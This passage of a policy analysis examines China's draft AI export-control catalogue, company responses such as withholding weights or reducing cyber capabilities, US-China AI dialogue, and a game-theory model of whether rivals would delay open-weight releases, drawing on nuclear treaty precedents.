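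Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies and describe the technology, its intended use, the recipient and the expected price, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) explains that each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

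Some companies have acted as if the duty covers such releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to a state-media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests officials did not use registration to hold up these releases, but it gives little evidence of how they would treat a model they considered dangerous.

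Public comments closed on 15 November 2026. No final text seems to have appeared by early December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article still called the proposal a consultation draft. The licence requirement, the exemption and the automatic licence therefore remain proposals, but the duty to register is in force.

### What companies did after the announcement

Chinese companies became more cautious before the rules were final. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of Hy4 before release and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

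The draft may have contributed to these decisions, but the timing doesn't prove it. Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep a strong model closed and was already moving that way. Companies also had growing evidence of misuse. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned that models' cyber capabilities would soon make real harm possible. Z.ai's security reviews of GLM-5.3 took place before August, so the October draft can't have caused them.

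Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk.

### Safety measure, bargaining tool or routine update

The commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI safe and under human control. It warns that criminals or other groups could use the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure. The proposed ban on tools that generate malicious code fits this explanation well. So does the biomedical section's ban on methods for making pathogens more dangerous, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes.

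Safety explains the large-model rule less well. A model does not become dangerous when it reaches 2 trillion parameters, and the automatic licence would let a company publish the model without first showing that it is safe. The draft also covers chip designs and software for translating China's minority languages, neither of which has much to do with cyberattacks.

Other commentators see the draft as a bargaining tool. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from a Hong Kong news site, argues that Beijing now has its own leverage against American controls on semiconductors. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, also presents the draft as a response to those controls. China used the catalogue this way in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, as The Straits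 Times recalled. In 2025, China's slow licensing of rare earth exports disrupted industries around the world.

Open weights give China little bargaining power because it can't withhold a model that it has already let everyone download. It could threaten to hold back the next one, but that would give foreign developers a reason to switch to other models, and China would lose some of the adoption that gave the threat its force.

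Chinese officials call the draft a routine update. The ministry says it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and is not targeting any country. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, points out in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the United States, the EU and Japan also regularly manage technology exports. The legal procedure is routine, but the immediate duty to register was new, and a consultant at Ankura told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance". The TikTok case also shows that Beijing can use a normal revision to gain leverage.

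ChinaTalk adds that the draft may be meant to protect intellectual property, which fits the large-model rule better. Exempting public technology while requiring a licence for private technology would protect what Chinese companies hold back when they publish weights, such as their training code. Cui similarly says that the catalogue can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. The malicious-code ban is probably aimed mainly at safety, and the large-model licence mainly at protecting valuable technology. Both would give officials more leverage.

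### Whether Beijing would have a veto others could use

The Chinese government can already stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. The draft would define in writing which models it covers and add a legal step before export at which officials could refuse permission. Colville thinks officials mainly want to monitor open-source releases, but warns that they could later use licences to delay, block or redirect them.

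The automatic licence would make refusals rare. Suppose country A had adopted China's draft before the disputed release. The developer would need a licence because its model used twice the compute threshold. If the procedure took ten working days, the developer could get the licence about two weeks after applying, well within the 30 days before publication. A's officials would not have to test the model or read B's results.

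The proposed bans would be closer to a veto. According to Akin, automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use one to publish a banned technology. It is unclear whether the bans would cover a general-purpose model that can write advanced malicious code. If they did, A's regulator could stop the developer from publishing it, but B would still depend on A to apply the ban.

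An international agreement could build on China's procedure by limiting when the licence is automatic. For example, a government could suspend the licence for 90 days if another country's institute submitted evidence of a serious risk, and would have to answer that evidence before allowing publication. The existing register could provide early notice if Beijing agreed to share the model's name and planned release date. Companies would also have to report test results, which matter more to the other country than the expected price of the export.

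The agreement would also need different thresholds, because a small model trained to help with biology could fall below all three of China's tests and still be dangerous. Negotiators would have to define what counts as an export as well. A developer might publish weights on a Chinese site and claim it had exported nothing, even though foreigners could download them. A treaty rule should apply to any publication that people abroad can access.

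China's draft covers changes that put Chinese technology under foreign control, so a developer could not escape the licence simply by moving its headquarters to a country with weaker rules. ChinaTalk connects this provision to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta before Beijing had the deal reversed.

If the United States and China signed an agreement based on export licences, China could delay a release through its commerce ministry, but the United States would first need a law or regulation covering published weights. US voluntary tests exclude open-weight models, and the power to block unsafe models is still only a Senate proposal.

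## Whether the United States and China would accept an arbiter

An agreement that used export licences to delay releases would work only if both governments wanted the delay. In 2026 the United States and China began formal talks on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has offered to let the other, or any international body, delay a release by one of its own companies.

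### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and China then confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the session. They also negotiate tariffs and farm purchases, so either side could offer a concession on AI in exchange for one on trade.

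The two presidents met again at the White House on 24 September. In a fact sheet published the next night, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), who described the fact sheet in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

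Bessent came closest to addressing releases in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against "illusions" about how far their interests would coincide. Exchanging methods could help two institutes run the same test, but it would give neither country any say, even an advisory one, in what the other publishes.

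After a third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry called for AI to stay under human control but didn't mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. One question raised in the Czech article is whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

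Presidents Biden and Xi reached a similar but narrower understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are fairly easy to make, because no government wants to lose control of its own forces. A limit on releasing model weights would require both countries to give up something they value.

The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. No public account of that meeting seems to have appeared by early December. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese publication Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

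### Whether they discussed open weights

Nothing published about the talks shows that the two governments discussed open-weight models. Berkowitz's account of the fact sheet doesn't mention them, and neither does The Straits Times' report of Bessent's speech. Officials may have raised the subject in private.

The United States and China had reasons both to raise and to avoid the release of model weights in their AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from "the Chinese models", which he called dangerous (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). That is a sweeping claim, and he didn't say whether he had put it to Beijing. As a defence, he proposed that American laboratories stay ahead. China was courting other countries with open-source AI as the dialogue began (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

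An exchange on testing before release could in principle include open-weight models. But the US government's voluntary tests exclude them, so American officials would be asking China to discuss a step they do not ask American companies to take.

### What they have refused

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His objection plainly covers an agency with a veto over American releases.

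Trump was more flexible about working with China alone. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but that he would reject any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The next day he announced some "joint guardrails" but, according to Frudd, gave no details. He therefore seems to object more to rules that other countries help write than to rules in general. A bilateral agreement might avoid that objection, but a 15-member council would not.

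At home his administration has chosen a voluntary accord with six companies. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor of its choice by the end of the year, and a committee of its board should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A government that prefers this arrangement to a domestic regulator is unlikely to accept a foreign one.

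In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on American laboratories to slow frontier AI development. The US government refused, partly because China wasn't slowing down. China also rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

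Beijing could refuse to slow AI development and still agree to delay the publication of weights, because a Chinese company can train its next model at full speed while keeping the last one's weights private for 90 days. The greater obstacle is that open weights have become part of China's foreign policy. About 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese models, by Trivium's count. Derivatives are a poor measure of influence, but a government that believes they are a good one will be reluctant to give up its lead.

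The two governments also disagree about where to make rules. In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for the world, and he said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Four days earlier, Xi had urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). China's position sounds more favourable to an arbiter, but Guo did not offer to let a UN body decide what DeepSeek or Alibaba may publish.

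### A two-country illustration

A hypothetical example shows when two rivals might hold back. Suppose the United States and China each have a similar model and must decide whether to publish its weights. A country that publishes alone gains influence *g*, and its rival loses the same amount. Any release also harms each country by *h*, for instance through cyberattacks. The harm is still *h* if both publish, because criminals who already have one model gain little from the other. In that case the gains in influence cancel out and only the harm remains.

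| What happens | Result for one country | If *g* = 3 and *h* = 2 | If *g* = 3 and *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It publishes alone | *g* − *h* | 1 | −2 |
| Only its rival publishes | −*g* − *h* | −5 | −8 |
| Both publish | −*h* | −2 | −5 |

When the harm is 2, each country does better by publishing, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 instead of −5 if the rival publishes. So both publish and get −2, though each would get 0 if both held back. An agreement would need a penalty above 1 to deter a country from publishing alone. A country that expected its rival to cheat would still publish unless the penalty was above 3.

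It is hard to see who would impose that penalty. The United States could threaten to sell China fewer chips, but it already tightened its limits on those sales three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it has less left to withhold. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy, as they tried to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China could slow its rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. Either measure would also hurt the country that used it.

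When the harm is 5, publishing alone leaves the publisher 2 worse off. Each country now prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, even without the threat of a penalty. But a country that expects its rival to publish will still publish, because −5 is better than −8. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above *g*/*h*, which here is 60%.

An international body without a veto could still help in this second case by giving each government good reason to trust the other. Advance notice of releases would help more than inspections of training, as long as both governments could compel their companies to give it.

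Current behaviour looks more like the first case. Chinese companies still publish strong models, and the United States government exempts open weights from its tests. This may be changing for cyberattacks, because Tencent and Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of new models this autumn without any agreement with the United States.

The example leaves out several things that would change the answer:

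- **Third countries.** If a French company were about to publish a similar model, the harm would arrive anyway. With a harm of 5, a country that held back would get −5, while one that published alone would get −2. The United States and China would therefore need other countries with capable developers to join them. The table also ignores the harm to countries such as Costa Rica, which have no say in the decision.
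- **Unequal harm.** Suppose a release would cost the United States 5 and China 2. China would gain 1 by publishing alone and the United States would lose 2. America would hold back if it trusted China, but China would have no reason to hold back without a penalty or a payment.
- **Repeated releases.** Companies publish new models every few months, so a country could answer its rival's release with one of its own. The prospect of losing future cooperation might keep both in line even when the harm from a single release is small.
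- **Benefits to users.** The table treats influence as something one country takes from the other, and gives no credit for the hospitals and researchers who use a free model.

The governments would also have to estimate *h* themselves. A and B disagree about exactly that number in the disputed release.

### What made the nuclear treaty possible

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) during a worse rivalry than the one between the United States and China today. In the mid-1960s, American troops were fighting in Vietnam against forces that Moscow was arming. But both governments wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and the Soviet Union was especially worried that West Germany would get them.

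The main dispute concerned an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. Moscow saw this as a way for West Germans to get near the weapons. Once Washington let the plan lapse, agreement became much easier. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank because they had not settled it. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It survived even though Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks later and the US Senate put off its approval until the following March.

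Rivalry alone doesn't rule out an agreement on AI. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, and that they joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war. The United States and China also both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, which gives them a shared interest in limiting what others can do.

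The NPT required much less of the superpowers than a release agreement would. They kept their weapons, and their promise to work towards disarmament had no deadline. Article I did forbid them to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, which resembles a ban on publishing weights. But by 1968 neither superpower wanted to give bombs away. The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, and China had since become a hostile nuclear power. The United States and China still expect to gain when foreigners adopt their models, so a ban on publishing weights would mean a loss for both.

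The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a limit on themselves in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from those tests harmed people in both countries, and each government could detect the other's explosions with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. A release of weights is similarly easy to observe, so the test ban is a better precedent for a fixed waiting period than for a ban on dangerous releases.

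Both nuclear treaties suggest that the United States and China could bargain with each other, but neither is a precedent for submitting to an arbiter, because the superpowers did not let an international body rule on their own weapons.

### Whether a major incident would bring agreement

Some people expect the governments to act only after a disaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was talking about military AI, but the same argument applies to a cyberattack or epidemic caused with a published model.

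Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases, according to Trivium China Podcast's summary of her interview. Because of how China handled Covid-19, she also expects Beijing would keep the details of such an incident secret. China could then stop its companies from publishing strong models and refuse to tell anyone why.

Secrecy could keep an incident from making the two governments more willing to hold back. In the illustration, if an incident convinced both that the harm from a release was 10 instead of 5, each would hold back with only 30% confidence in the other, down from 60%. But if one government hid the incident, the other would not raise its estimate of the harm and would still need 60%. If the other government discovered the cover-up, its confidence might fall below even 30%.

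Past crises have sometimes led quickly to international agreements, but not always. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet leaders, who both knew how close it had come to war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a partial nuclear test ban. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for more than two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Yet by September the IAEA's members, including the Soviet Union, had adopted a convention that requires governments to report such accidents quickly. During the Covid-19 outbreak, officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors for warning colleagues. Governments did not adopt a global pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out of it.

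Chernobyl suggests that secrecy need not prevent an agreement if other countries can detect the event themselves. Swedish instruments measured the fallout, and nobody could seriously deny its source. An AI incident may leave weaker evidence. If criminals used a modified Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, investigators might struggle to identify the model, and Beijing could dispute their finding or say that the hospitals should have fixed their software. Bessent already blames Chinese models for AI attacks in general, so Washington might well respond first with sanctions. If the same thing happened to Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials could quietly tighten export licences, and the United States might never learn what the model had done.

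Misuse on a smaller scale has led to caution at home but no joint rule. The American and Chinese leaders met the month after reports that hackers had used a DeepSeek model and, as far as is publicly known, did not discuss the reports.

The incident channel could reduce secrecy if the two governments agreed in advance on what they must report. The convention adopted after Chernobyl lists what a government must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident. A similar list for AI might require a government to name the model, describe what the attackers did with it and say whether its weights were public. As Berkowitz describes it, the channel has no such list. In the disputed release, B could use the channel to warn A before publication only if A accepted that a planned release counts as an incident.
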